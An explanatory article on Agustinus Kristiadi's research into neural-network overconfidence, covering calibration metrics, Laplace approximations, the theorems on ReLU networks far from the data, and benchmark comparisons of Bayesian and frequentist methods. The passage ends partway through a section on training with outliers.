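# Agustinus Kristiadi's views on uncertainty quantification for reliable and safe deep learning

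## Why a neural network should know when it does not know

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how far to trust a model's predictions. Most current image and language systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. A trained classifier gives each new input a label and a number between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability that the label is right. That number is often too high, and researchers in this field try to measure by how much and correct it.

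Agustinus Kristiadi works on this problem at Western University in London, Ontario, where he has been an assistant professor of computer science since July 2025. According to his *Resume*, he did his doctorate at the University of Tübingen from 2019 to January 2023, under Philipp Hennig and Matthias Hein, and was then a postdoctoral fellow at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, until June 2025. His thesis won an award from a German Research Foundation programme for the best doctoral thesis on the theory of deep learning. Kristiadi writes on his website that he is now interested in solving scientific problems with algorithms that take their own uncertainty into account.

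### The case for deferring to a human

Kristiadi gives his fullest account of why uncertainty quantification matters for safety on the first page of his thesis, *Low-Cost Bayesian Methods for Fixing Neural Networks' Overconfidence* (2022). He argues that neural networks must be safe and robust because their strong predictive performance has led people to use them in more and more practical applications. One way to make them safer is to calibrate their confidence, so that predictions made with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. A calibrated system can pass a doubtful case to a human expert, while an uncalibrated one may make a wrong prediction with high confidence, which could be disastrous in a self-driving vehicle or a medical diagnosis.

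Kristiadi makes this case in two short paragraphs and cites no accident or misdiagnosis in support. The strength of his claim varies slightly within the thesis. Calibration is "paramount in safety-critical applications" in the abstract, "one way" to make networks safe in the introduction, and an important function of safe predictive systems in the conclusion. The introduction's version seems closest to what his argument supports. The harm in question is a confident mistake by a predictive system, and calibration is one remedy among others.

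Kristiadi puts more emphasis on convenience when he writes for a wider audience. In a post for the research blog Machine Learning for Science, he and Hennig call predictions far from the training data "catastrophically overconfident" and suggest that the ideal answer there would be "I don't know". They don't mention cars or patients, and they recommend their method because it takes a few extra lines of code and works on a network that is already trained. Convenience is also the main selling point in his blog post *Modern Arts of Laplace Approximations* (2021). The post with Hennig also makes a stronger claim than his thesis. It says the method prevents overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, while the thesis abstract says it helps to mitigate the problem. The thesis wording is closer to the mathematics, which puts an upper limit on confidence far from the data but doesn't necessarily make that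 limit low.

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans through a classifier, accepts answers with at least 90% confidence, and sends the other scans to a radiologist. It accepts 600 answers, with an average confidence of 95%. If the network is calibrated, about 5% of those answers are wrong, so about 30 errors go through without human review. If the network's accuracy on those scans is only 85%, 90 errors go through. The confidence scores are the same in both cases, so the hospital would have no reason to suspect the extra 60 errors unless it checked the answers against the truth.

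The benefit also depends on the radiologist, whose competence Kristiadi takes for granted on that first page. The other 400 scans are presumably harder, and a radiologist who misreads one in ten of them adds 40 errors, more than the calibrated classifier made on the 600.

Bayesian decision theory can justify the 90% threshold. Kristiadi's later monograph *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) opens with the theory's standard rule, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, given what you believe. In his example, a doctor weighs beliefs about a patient's disease against the effects of the possible drugs. For the scans, suppose that an undetected error is ten times as bad as a referral and that the radiologist makes no mistakes. If a referral counts as a loss of 1, accepting an answer with a probability *p* of being right has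 an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*), which falls below 1 once *p* exceeds 0.9. So 90% is the right threshold under these assumptions, but only if the scores are true probabilities. If they run ten points high, an answer at the threshold has an 80% chance of being right, and accepting it has an expected loss of 2, twice that of a referral.

The idea that a system should flag its own limits extends well beyond Kristiadi's work. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, a primer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle, and warns that building such systems is harder than it looks. For language models, Nguyen-Hien, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*,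 report that efforts to make deployed systems reliable still consist mostly of rejecting uncertain outputs. They regard this strategy as conservative and blame a lack of tools for distinguishing sources of uncertainty. Their complaint is a fair one about deferral in general, because the radiologist can learn from a low score that something is wrong with a case, but not what it is.

### Measuring confidence

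Most of the evidence for and against Kristiadi's methods consists of a few standard scores, which Kristiadi defines in the thesis. A classifier assigns a probability to each of its labels, and these probabilities add up to one. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities, which belongs to the label it predicts.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

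ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of predictions in bin *i* and n is the total. A lower ECE is better. The overconfident classifier's scans from the earlier example form two bins. The 600 accepted scans have confidence 95% and accuracy 85%, a gap of ten points. If the 400 referred scans have confidence 70% and accuracy 65%, a gap of five points, the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

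A low ECE does not by itself make deferral work. A classifier that gives 60% confidence to every scan and is right on 60% of them has an ECE of zero, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The test images also usually come from the same source as the training images, so a good ECE on them does not guarantee a good ECE on images from elsewhere.

That second gap matters a great deal for safety because real systems receive kinds of inputs that were absent from their training. These are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning that they come from a different source than the training data. A classifier whose only labels are "healthy" and "pneumonia" must still split its probability between them when given a picture of a knee. Neither label can be right, so the best it can do is give low confidence to both.

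One can turn this into a detector by treating inputs above a confidence threshold as familiar and those below it as OOD. Two scores measure how well the detector works. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. If the hospital's threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 ordinary chest scans and 300 of 1,000 knee pictures, the FPR95 is 30%.

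Both OOD detection scores, AUROC and FPR95, depend only on how the confidences rank the inputs. A method that lowers every confidence but keeps their order can improve calibration a lot and leave both scores unchanged. Good calibration is therefore only weak evidence of good OOD detection, and vice versa.

### From one set of weights to many

Why should a network be overconfident in the first place? Kristiadi's diagnosis is that ordinary training keeps one set of weights and throws away all information about how well the data pin those weights down. A network of this kind is point-estimated: each weight has a single fixed value. (His papers use the label "MAP", for maximum a posteriori.)

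The alternative starts from Bayes' rule. Write θ for all the weights together and D for the training data. Then

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Z

The prior p(θ) describes which weights are plausible before anyone sees the data, and the likelihood p(D | θ) describes how well particular weights explain the data. Their product, divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights after seeing the data. Kristiadi shows that the common loss function for classifiers is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, and that the common penalty on large weights corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Ordinary training, which minimises the two together, therefore finds a peak of the posterior, and a point-estimated network uses only the weights at that peak.

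A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over the posterior instead:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Suppose two sets of weights fit the training scans equally well. On an ordinary scan, their predictions agree, and the average is as confident as either one. On an unusual scan, the first gives 99% to "healthy" and the second gives 99% to "pneumonia". A point-estimated network uses only one set of weights, so it would be 99% confident, whereas averaging the two predictions gives each diagnosis 50%. The key idea of the thesis is that disagreement among plausible weights indicates what the training data did not settle.

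Plausible weights can agree on a wrong prediction, and averaging then does not reveal the mistake. Language models have a similar problem. A popular check is to submit the same prompt several times and see whether the answers match. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that this measures the model's confidence in itself, and that even a very good model can be confidently wrong.

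The practical obstacle is Z. Computing it means integrating over every possible setting of millions of weights, which nobody can do exactly, so every Bayesian neural network in practice relies on an approximate posterior. Kristiadi's preferred tool is the Laplace approximation, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774 and which the physicist David MacKay adapted to neural networks in 1992. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian, the multidimensional bell curve:

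p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ*, Σ), with Σ = (∇²L(θ*))⁻¹

The mean θ* is the set of trained weights. L is the training loss, including the penalty on large weights. Its Hessian at θ*, written ∇²L(θ*), is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction around θ*. The covariance Σ, which sets the spread of the Gaussian, is the inverse of this Hessian.

The first-order term in the Taylor expansion of L around θ* vanishes because the slope is zero at a minimum, so to second order L is a constant plus a quadratic. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior is Gaussian. With a single weight, its variance is the inverse of the second derivative of the loss. If the second derivative is 100, the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the data constrain the weight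 tightly. If the second derivative is 1, the standard deviation is 1 and a wide range of values remains plausible.

The Laplace approximation is a post-hoc method, meaning it works on an existing network without retraining it. This is possible because everything in the formula is available once ordinary training has finished. The main alternatives need more computation. Variational Bayes replaces ordinary training with a larger optimisation, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long series of random steps through the space of weights, designed so that the points it visits eventually become samples from the true posterior. It is the most faithful of these methods, but it is notorious for the amount of computation it needs.

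The Gaussian describes the posterior around one peak and can be badly off further away. Kristiadi and Hennig warn readers of Machine Learning for Science that it captures only part of the true distribution. The Hessian is also enormous. For a network with a million weights, it has a trillion entries. One way to reduce its size is last-layer Laplace, which applies the approximation only to the final layer and keeps all the other weights fixed. A final layer that connects 512 internal features to ten labels has 5,120 weights, ignoring a few constants. Its Hessian has about 26 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

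### Four claims, and whose they are

Nearly all of this work is joint, so attributing views to Kristiadi takes some care. The thesis, the blog and the 2025 monograph are his alone. Kristiadi's *Publication List* gives the rule of thumb that first authors lead a paper, and last authors usually supply the idea and direct the project. The thesis is more exact, with tables that divide up the credit for the papers behind its chapters. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning, but Kristiadi is one of 25 authors, so his name there shows little more than broad sympathy.

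Kristiadi's argument consists of four claims. The first is that ordinary networks are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and two colleagues published the best-known proof of this in 2019 for ReLU networks, a very common type built from linear layers and the function max(0, z). Kristiadi starts from their result and adds that networks are also overconfident near the training data.

He also claims that a little Bayesian treatment helps, even when it covers only the last layer. This is the claim we can most safely attribute to him, because he did most of the work on the 2020 paper it comes from, *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, written with Hein and Hennig. According to the table in the thesis, he contributed 80% of the idea, 85% of the writing, and all of the analysis, experiments and code.

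The view that the treatment need not take much computation is more a group position than Kristiadi's own. Its main statement is the 2021 paper *Laplace Redux*, which rejects as misconceptions the beliefs that the Laplace approximation is hard to implement and bound to do worse than its competitors. Its six authors contributed equally to the idea. Kristiadi is one of four lead authors, who each contributed a quarter of the experiments and code and a fifth of the analysis and writing.

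Kristiadi limits his other claims by adding that Bayesian treatment alone is not enough for detecting OOD inputs. He concedes in the thesis that even recent Bayesian networks tend to do worse at this than the best methods from frequentist statistics, which treats probability as long-run frequency. He attributes this to the frequentist methods' training on examples of OOD inputs, which the Bayesian networks had not received, and proposes giving them such examples too. In the monograph, he asks whether one should be Bayesian or frequentist, and answers "Both!"

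## What the theorems prove about confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the claim that ordinary networks are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs for one kind of input, points very far from all the training data. Their paper, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a ReLU network's confidence almost always approaches 100% as the input moves farther from the data.

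### Why confidence goes to 100%

The ReLU function, max(0, z), has two straight pieces, one flat and one sloping. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor d moves the point dx away from the origin along a straight line. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so the line can't return to one it has left. Beyond some distance, the point therefore stays in a single region, where each output changes at a constant rate as d grows.

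A classifier turns its outputs f₁, …, f_K into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(f_j), which depends only on the gaps between the outputs. If the lines have different slopes, the gaps between the output with the largest slope and the others grow in proportion to d, and the probability of that class tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two outputs share the same linear part in any region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this assumption.

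With two classes, the network needs only one output f, and its confidence is sigmoid(|f|), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If f = 2d, the confidence is 88% at the original input, where d = 1, and 99.9999998% at d = 10.

A popular post-hoc correction called temperature scaling divides all outputs by a constant T, chosen to fit held-out data. With T = 4, the confidence in this example drops to 62% at d = 1. But f/T = d/2 still grows without limit, as it would for any fixed T, and at d = 10 the confidence is back up to 99.3%. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network is highly confident on inputs far from the data.

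Not every classifier behaves like this. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade to zero with distance from the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far away. The theorem doesn't apply to some modern networks either. Layer normalisation, a standard component of the transformers behind language models, keeps a network's outputs bounded by rescaling its internal values. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that networks with layer normalisation therefore cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence far away. Their confidence could still level off at a value as high as 99.9%.

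The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying a photograph by 1,000 doesn't produce a valid image, and Hein and colleagues concede that their result does not directly apply to images. It applies better to laboratory readings, where a data feed that switches from grams to milligrams multiplies its values by 1,000. A ReLU network's confidence in its diagnosis could rise as a result.

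### What a Gaussian over the weights changes

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, start from the same straight lines. They replace the fixed weights of a two-class network with a Gaussian of covariance Σ centred on the trained values, and examine how confidence changes as d grows.

They first approximate the output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, so the output at x has a mean m, which is the ordinary network's output, and a variance v = gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The prediction is then the average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian. That average has no exact formula, but the sigmoid is very close to a rescaled cumulative Gaussian curve (the "probit" function), for which the average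 is easy to compute. The result is

confidence ≈ sigmoid( |m| / √(1 + (π/8) v) )

With v = 0 this is the ordinary network's confidence. A larger v shrinks the number inside the sigmoid and moves the confidence towards 50%.

Far from the data, m is a straight line in d. The gradient g is also linear in d, because a small change in a weight tilts that line, which shifts m by an amount that grows in proportion to d. Since v is quadratic in g, it grows like d². The square root in the formula therefore grows like d, as does |m|, so their ratio approaches a constant and the confidence levels off below 100%.

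The table shows this for m = 2d and several choices of v. The last column anticipates a later repair.

| Scaling factor d | Ordinary network (v = 0) | v = d² | v = 25d² | v = d³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 65% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 65% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 96% | 65% | 58% |
| Limit | 100% | 96% | 65% | 50% |

In the column for v = d², confidence rises towards a ceiling of 96% as the input moves away from the data. This satisfies the theorem, but confidence that grows with distance is not reassuring. The proof shows that this always happens in the outermost region when the network has no constant terms. With v = 25d² the ceiling is a more useful 65%, but the confidence at d = 1 is also 65%, down from 88% with v = d².

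The general bound can be much weaker than either column. For a Gaussian on the last layer only, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit is at most

sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min) )

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of trained last-layer weights and λ_min is the variance in the direction that the Gaussian leaves least uncertain. If ‖μ‖ = 10 and λ_min = 0.01, the bound is sigmoid(160), which no computer could distinguish from 100% in ordinary arithmetic. The actual confidence may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

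Uncertainty in the last layer's weights is enough to keep the limit of the confidence below 100%. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Because the earlier layers are themselves a ReLU network, the features are linear in d far from the data. When the weights in the sum are uncertain, its mean therefore grows like d and its variance like d², which is sufficient for the proof. Making the earlier layers uncertain too changes the value of the limit.

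This correction also leaves two-class decisions unchanged. The network switches from one label to the other where m = 0, and dividing m by a positive number cannot change its sign. Accuracy therefore stays the same, which is useful to anyone who already has a working classifier. With more classes, the label can change because the corresponding formula divides each class's output by a different number. If the leading class has output 3 and variance 10, and its rival has output 2.5 and variance 0, the division reduces the leader's output to about 1.35 and leaves the rival's at 2.5, so the label changes.

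The reliance on approximations is a smaller weakness for the last-layer version than for the all-layer version. In the last-layer version, the first step is exact because the output is linear in the last layer's weights. The probit step can also be avoided in the limit. Far from the data, the sigmoid acts like a switch between 0 and 1, so the average is the share of the Gaussian on one side of zero. For v = d², that share is 97.7%, compared with 96% from the formula, and for v = 25d² it is 65.5%, compared with 65.4%. In the all-layer version, the output is not linear in the weights, so the approximation can fail for weights far from the trained ones.

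### Tests on scaled noise

The width of the Gaussian depends partly on the prior. In the Laplace approximation, a larger prior variance gives a larger Σ and lowers confidence both near the data and far from it. Kristiadi and colleagues choose the prior variance after training. They search for a value that keeps the probability of the right label high on held-out images and spreads probability evenly across the labels on images of random noise. The prior in these experiments is therefore a tuned setting rather than a belief held before seeing the data.

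They then test the networks on noise. For the two-class experiments, they use the two classes that are hardest to tell apart in each of four standard image collections, and multiply the pixel values of 2,000 noise images by 100. On the pair from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ordinary network has an average confidence of 98.9% on the scaled noise, and temperature scaling lowers this only to 97.6%. Last-layer Laplace lowers it to 50.6%, almost exactly the ideal of 50%, and raises the AUROC from 11.3% to 99.5%. The 11.3% means that the ordinary network was usually more confident about noise than about photographs.

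The drawback was that average confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. Accuracy cannot have changed, so either the first figure was much too high or the second is much too low. Temperature scaling, which is tuned to match confidence to accuracy, gives 90.5%, which suggests that the Laplace network is underconfident by about 14 points. The gap is larger on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where temperature scaling gives 100.0% and last-layer Laplace gives 79.4%. A hospital that refers every case below 90% confidence to a radiologist would refer many more easy cases if it used the Laplace network.

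The proof covers only two-class problems, and Kristiadi and colleagues write that extending it to more classes is "not straightforward". Instead, they test problems with more classes experimentally, using noise multiplied by 2,000. The table gives the average confidence on this noise for the ordinary network, for last-layer Laplace, and for an all-layer version that uses a compressed (Kronecker-factored) form of the Hessian. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

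| Training data | Ideal | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 10% | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

Last-layer Laplace is clearly the best method on three of the four datasets but nearly useless on MNIST, where its AUROC is 9.6%, compared with 97.3% for the all-layer version. The paper nevertheless concludes that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data, and it doesn't discuss the exception. One possible explanation is a loose bound, since the theory allows a limit of 99.9%. The MNIST result is awkward for the claim that a little Bayes is enough, especially as MNIST is the easiest of the four datasets. But the all-layer version takes 21.5 seconds to make predictions for the MNIST test set, compared with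 0.9 seconds for last-layer Laplace and 0.4 for the ordinary network.

All of these tests use inputs that no camera could produce. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that the scaled noise lies outside the space of images and present it as a check on how the method would behave in problems with unbounded inputs. The tests are a reasonable check on the theorem, but they provide very little evidence about how a classifier of chest images would respond to a picture of a knee.

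### Making uncertainty grow faster

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig soon criticised their own result. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), they write that Bayesian networks can still be overconfident far from the data because the bound may be loose. They trace the problem to the variance v, which grows like d² in a network with a finite number of ReLU features, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. If the variance grew faster, confidence would fall to its minimum far from the data.

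Their solution is to add infinitely many features. With a single input x, imagine functions of the form max(0, x − c), whose kinks c are spaced evenly from zero outwards without end. Each function gets a small random weight with mean zero. At position x, only the functions with kinks between 0 and x are active, and each contributes (x − c)² to the variance. As the spacing shrinks, the total becomes

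σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ² x³ / 3

where σ² sets the overall scale. The variance is cubic because moving outwards makes each active function larger and also switches on new ones. A mirror-image set covers negative inputs, and with several inputs the authors average the variances. The sum of all these random functions is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian.

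Adding this process to a trained Bayesian network leaves m unchanged, because the random weights have mean zero. It barely changes v near the origin, where x³ is tiny, so the method requires the user to centre and scale the data first. Far away, |m| grows like d and the square root in the probit formula grows like d to the power 1.5, so their ratio shrinks like 1/√d and the confidence falls towards 50%. The theorem also removes the restriction to two classes, proving that with C classes the confidence falls towards 1/C. The decline can be slow. In the earlier example with v = d³, confidence is still 58% at d = 100.

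Kristiadi and colleagues also scale real test images instead of noise. Plain last-layer Laplace again does worst on MNIST, where its confidence stays far above the ideal 10% however large the scaling factor. With the extra features, its confidence falls to 10% at a fairly small factor and changes little on the original images.

The basic version does little for unfamiliar inputs close to the data because the variance it adds there is negligible. Kristiadi and his coauthors therefore apply the same construction to the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the training images than it does in pixel space. On MNIST, this cuts the average FPR95 over five OOD test sets from 24.8% to 3.6% when they tune the scale of the extra variance on synthetic noise. That tuning makes the ECE slightly worse.

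One can fairly object that the cubic growth doesn't come from the data. The authors see it as uncertainty that a finite network misses, and the construction is natural for ReLU functions. But any variance that grew faster than d² would give the same limit. The extra term builds in the judgement that a model's predictions should be completely uncertain at a great distance from the data, and the theorem confirms that the term grows fast enough to make them so.

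### A guarantee without Bayes

A distribution over weights may be unnecessary for building in that judgement. Rashid, Kristiadi and colleagues prove a guarantee for a network with a single fixed set of weights. They add an extra class for "none of the above" and compute its output from the squares of the last layer's features, with positive weights. Far from the data, the features grow like d, so the ordinary outputs grow at most like d while the extra output grows like d². As d increases, the extra class eventually has the largest output for almost every input to a ReLU network.

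This guarantee also holds only far enough from the data. Suppose that the two ordinary classes have outputs 2d and 0, and the extra class has output 0.1d² − 5. The extra class has the largest output only beyond about d = 22, and at d = 10 the network still gives more than 99.99% to an ordinary class. The crossover point depends on training, and Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images. Their method therefore requires more than Laplace does, although ten rounds of fine-tuning on an existing network are enough.

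They test the method on noise multiplied by 10,000, with networks trained on five image datasets. Its FPR95 is 0% in every case, while the ordinary network's is at least 99.4%. With an extra class but no squares, as in Kristiadi's earlier work, the FPR95 ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the dataset and the direction of scaling, so the squares make the method reliable. Fitting a mixture of Gaussians to an ordinary network's features also gives 0% throughout. The comparison includes no Laplace network, so it doesn't show which approach works better in practice.

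It does show that overconfidence far from the data can be cured while keeping the weights fixed. This wasn't entirely new, since the infinite-feature paper already credits Alexander Meinke and Hein with a non-Bayesian guarantee based on modelling the density of the data. The 2020 paper on being "a bit" Bayesian calls Bayesian treatment a sufficient condition, which is consistent with these results. Its stronger claim, that ignoring uncertainty about the weights is "the primary cause" of the problem, is harder to defend. The growth of the outputs is at least as good a candidate, since changing how one output grows can remove the problem even with fixed weights.

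Even the 2020 theorem does not use Bayes' rule. Kristiadi and colleagues state that their Gaussian need not be a posterior, and the proof works for any Gaussian that leaves some uncertainty in every direction. The Laplace approximation adds a way to choose the Gaussian's shape from the training data. A good shape matters most for inputs at moderate distances, which a limit as d goes to infinity does not describe.

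## What benchmark experiments show about cheap methods and unfamiliar inputs

Most unfamiliar inputs are photographs of new kinds of objects, or of familiar objects in fog. They are not extremely far from the training data, so the theorems about distant inputs guarantee little for them. The evidence here comes from benchmarks, in which researchers train a network on one public image collection, feed it images from another, and score its confidence. The results support Kristiadi's view that a Bayesian correction can add little computation. They are much weaker evidence that it helps a network recognise unfamiliar images.

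### What a Laplace approximation costs

In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) note that few practitioners use Bayesian neural networks. Critics say these networks are hard to implement, finicky to tune, compute-intensive to train and difficult to scale to modern models. Daxberger and colleagues accept much of this criticism for the popular methods. Variational Bayes requires changes to the training procedure and the architecture, and training a deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute as training one. The Laplace approximation needs only a trained network and the curvature of its loss, which recent software can compute efficiently.

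Their paper introduced the software library laplace-torch, which offers many versions of the method and a default for users who don't want to choose. The default treats only the last layer as uncertain and compresses its curvature matrix by Kronecker factorisation, which approximates the matrix by a product of two small ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs do. For the last layer described earlier, with 512 features and ten labels, the two factors have 512² + 10² = 262,244 entries, about 1% as many as the full matrix.

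The library then sets the width of the prior by maximising the constant Z in Bayes' rule, which the Laplace approximation estimates as

Z ≈ exp(−L(θ*)) × (2π)^(D/2) × √(det Σ)

where D is the number of uncertain weights. Z is the probability that the model gave to the training labels before training, averaged over the prior. A very narrow prior makes the trained weights implausible, and a very wide one spends most of its probability on weights that fit badly, so Z is highest somewhere in between. This tuning requires no held-out images and no examples of noise, unlike the tuning in the 2020 paper on ReLU networks.

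The recipe predicts with the probit formula, so each input goes through the network only once and prediction takes about as long as before. In the paper's timings, variational Bayes, deep ensembles and a sampling method took two to five times as long as the ordinary network. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to snapshots of the weights from extra training, took more than ten times as long to make predictions.

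Researchers are still developing these tools. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, present a JAX counterpart to laplace-torch. It comes from Hennig's group, without Kristiadi's involvement, and does not yet include Kronecker factorisation. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites Kristiadi's work from 2020 and 2022.

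The laplax paper also shows, on a toy problem, that a method that takes little compute can still need careful tuning. Weber and colleagues fitted a noisy sine wave and measured the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the right answer. Last-layer Laplace scored 1.53 when they tuned only the prior, and a much better 0.48 when they also tuned the assumed noise level.

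### Lower confidence without better detection

Daxberger and colleagues compared the methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The out-of-distribution images were house numbers, indoor and outdoor scenes, and photographs from CIFAR-100. The ensemble had five networks, the sampling method kept 12 sets of weights, and SWAG kept 40 snapshots.

| Method | Memory | Mean confidence on OOD images | AUROC |
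|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11 MB | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 12 MB | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Variational Bayes | 22 MB | 58.8% | 88.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 55 MB | 65.4% | 94.0% |
| Sampling method | 132 MB | 69.4% | 90.6% |
| SWAG | 440 MB | 68.1% | 91.3% |

Laplace does very well on memory, and its mean confidence on OOD images is seven points lower than the ordinary network's. But its AUROC is only 0.1 points higher, well within the reported ±0.5. The paper stresses that Laplace detects OOD images better than variational Bayes, the sampling method and SWAG, but the ordinary network also beats those three methods by almost the same margin.

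The probit formula shrinks an output more when its variance is larger, but it can lower confidence without improving the ranking. Suppose a two-class network outputs 3 for a familiar image and 4 for an OOD image. Without the formula, its confidence is 95% on the familiar image and 98% on the OOD image, which is the wrong order. If both outputs have a variance of 5, the formula lowers these confidences to 85% and 91%, and the order is still wrong. The order changes only if the OOD output has a sufficiently larger variance. With a variance of 15, confidence on the OOD image falls to 82%, below the 85% on the familiar image.

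In last-layer Laplace, the variance depends on the features that the fixed earlier layers compute. An unfamiliar object whose features closely resemble those of a familiar one therefore gets a similar variance, and its place in the ranking hardly changes. Variational Bayes has the lowest confidence on OOD images in the table but also the worst AUROC, so it must have lowered confidence on many familiar images too.

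If the Laplace approximation leaves the ranking of scans by confidence unchanged, a hospital could refer the same scans to its radiologist by raising the confidence threshold on its original network.

Laplace does improve calibration. It had the lowest ECE of all the methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and it kept the original network's accuracy. On blurred or otherwise corrupted images, every Bayesian method was much better calibrated than the ordinary network, and Laplace was competitive with the ensemble.

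Compressing the curvature matrix could cause some of the weakness in detection. With a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, an all-layer Laplace approximation had an AUROC of 83.6% with Kronecker factors and 87.6% with the full matrix. Using the full matrix doubled the prediction time. On CIFAR-10, however, a last-layer version with an uncompressed matrix had an AUROC of only 92.4%.

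### A more accurate posterior

The Gaussian shape of the approximation is another possible source of error. Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig (2022), in *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested how much a more accurate posterior helps. For reference, they applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method they call the gold standard, to the last layer only. They also proposed a quick fix that passes samples from the Laplace Gaussian through a normalizing flow, a chain of simple invertible functions trained to bend the Gaussian towards the true posterior. Training a chain of five takes just over a minute on a consumer graphics card.

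On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was 49.2% for Laplace, 46.8% with a chain of five, 46.1% with a chain of thirty, and 46.0% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The chains therefore nearly match Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes more computation. But Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still accepts 46% of OOD images as familiar, so the Gaussian shape accounts for only about three points of the error, and that difference is close to the reported margins of about ±2.4. This experiment doesn't rule out that an accurate posterior over all the weights could do better.

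The good calibration of laplace-torch's default recipe, which uses the probit formula, may be partly luck. In the paper's Fashion-MNIST results, Laplace had an ECE of 3.3% with this formula, but 10.5% when Kristiadi and colleagues instead averaged predictions over 10,000 sampled sets of weights, which should be the more accurate calculation. They attribute this to two errors that offset each other. The Laplace approximation is often underconfident on large networks, while the probit formula for several classes ignores correlations between the outputs and so tends towards overconfidence.

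Temperature scaling also did well on familiar images. Its negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 was 0.155, against 0.158 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.167 for Laplace. It roughly tied with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on Fashion-MNIST and did worse on CIFAR-100. Anyone who wants calibrated confidence only on familiar inputs can therefore use temperature scaling, which takes even less computation than Laplace.

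### Adding outliers to the training data

In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) suggest that Bayesian networks lag behind the best frequentist methods in detecting unfamiliar inputs for a practical rather than philosophical reason: only the frequentist methods had been trained on outliers. Kristiadi later gives the same explanation in his thesis.

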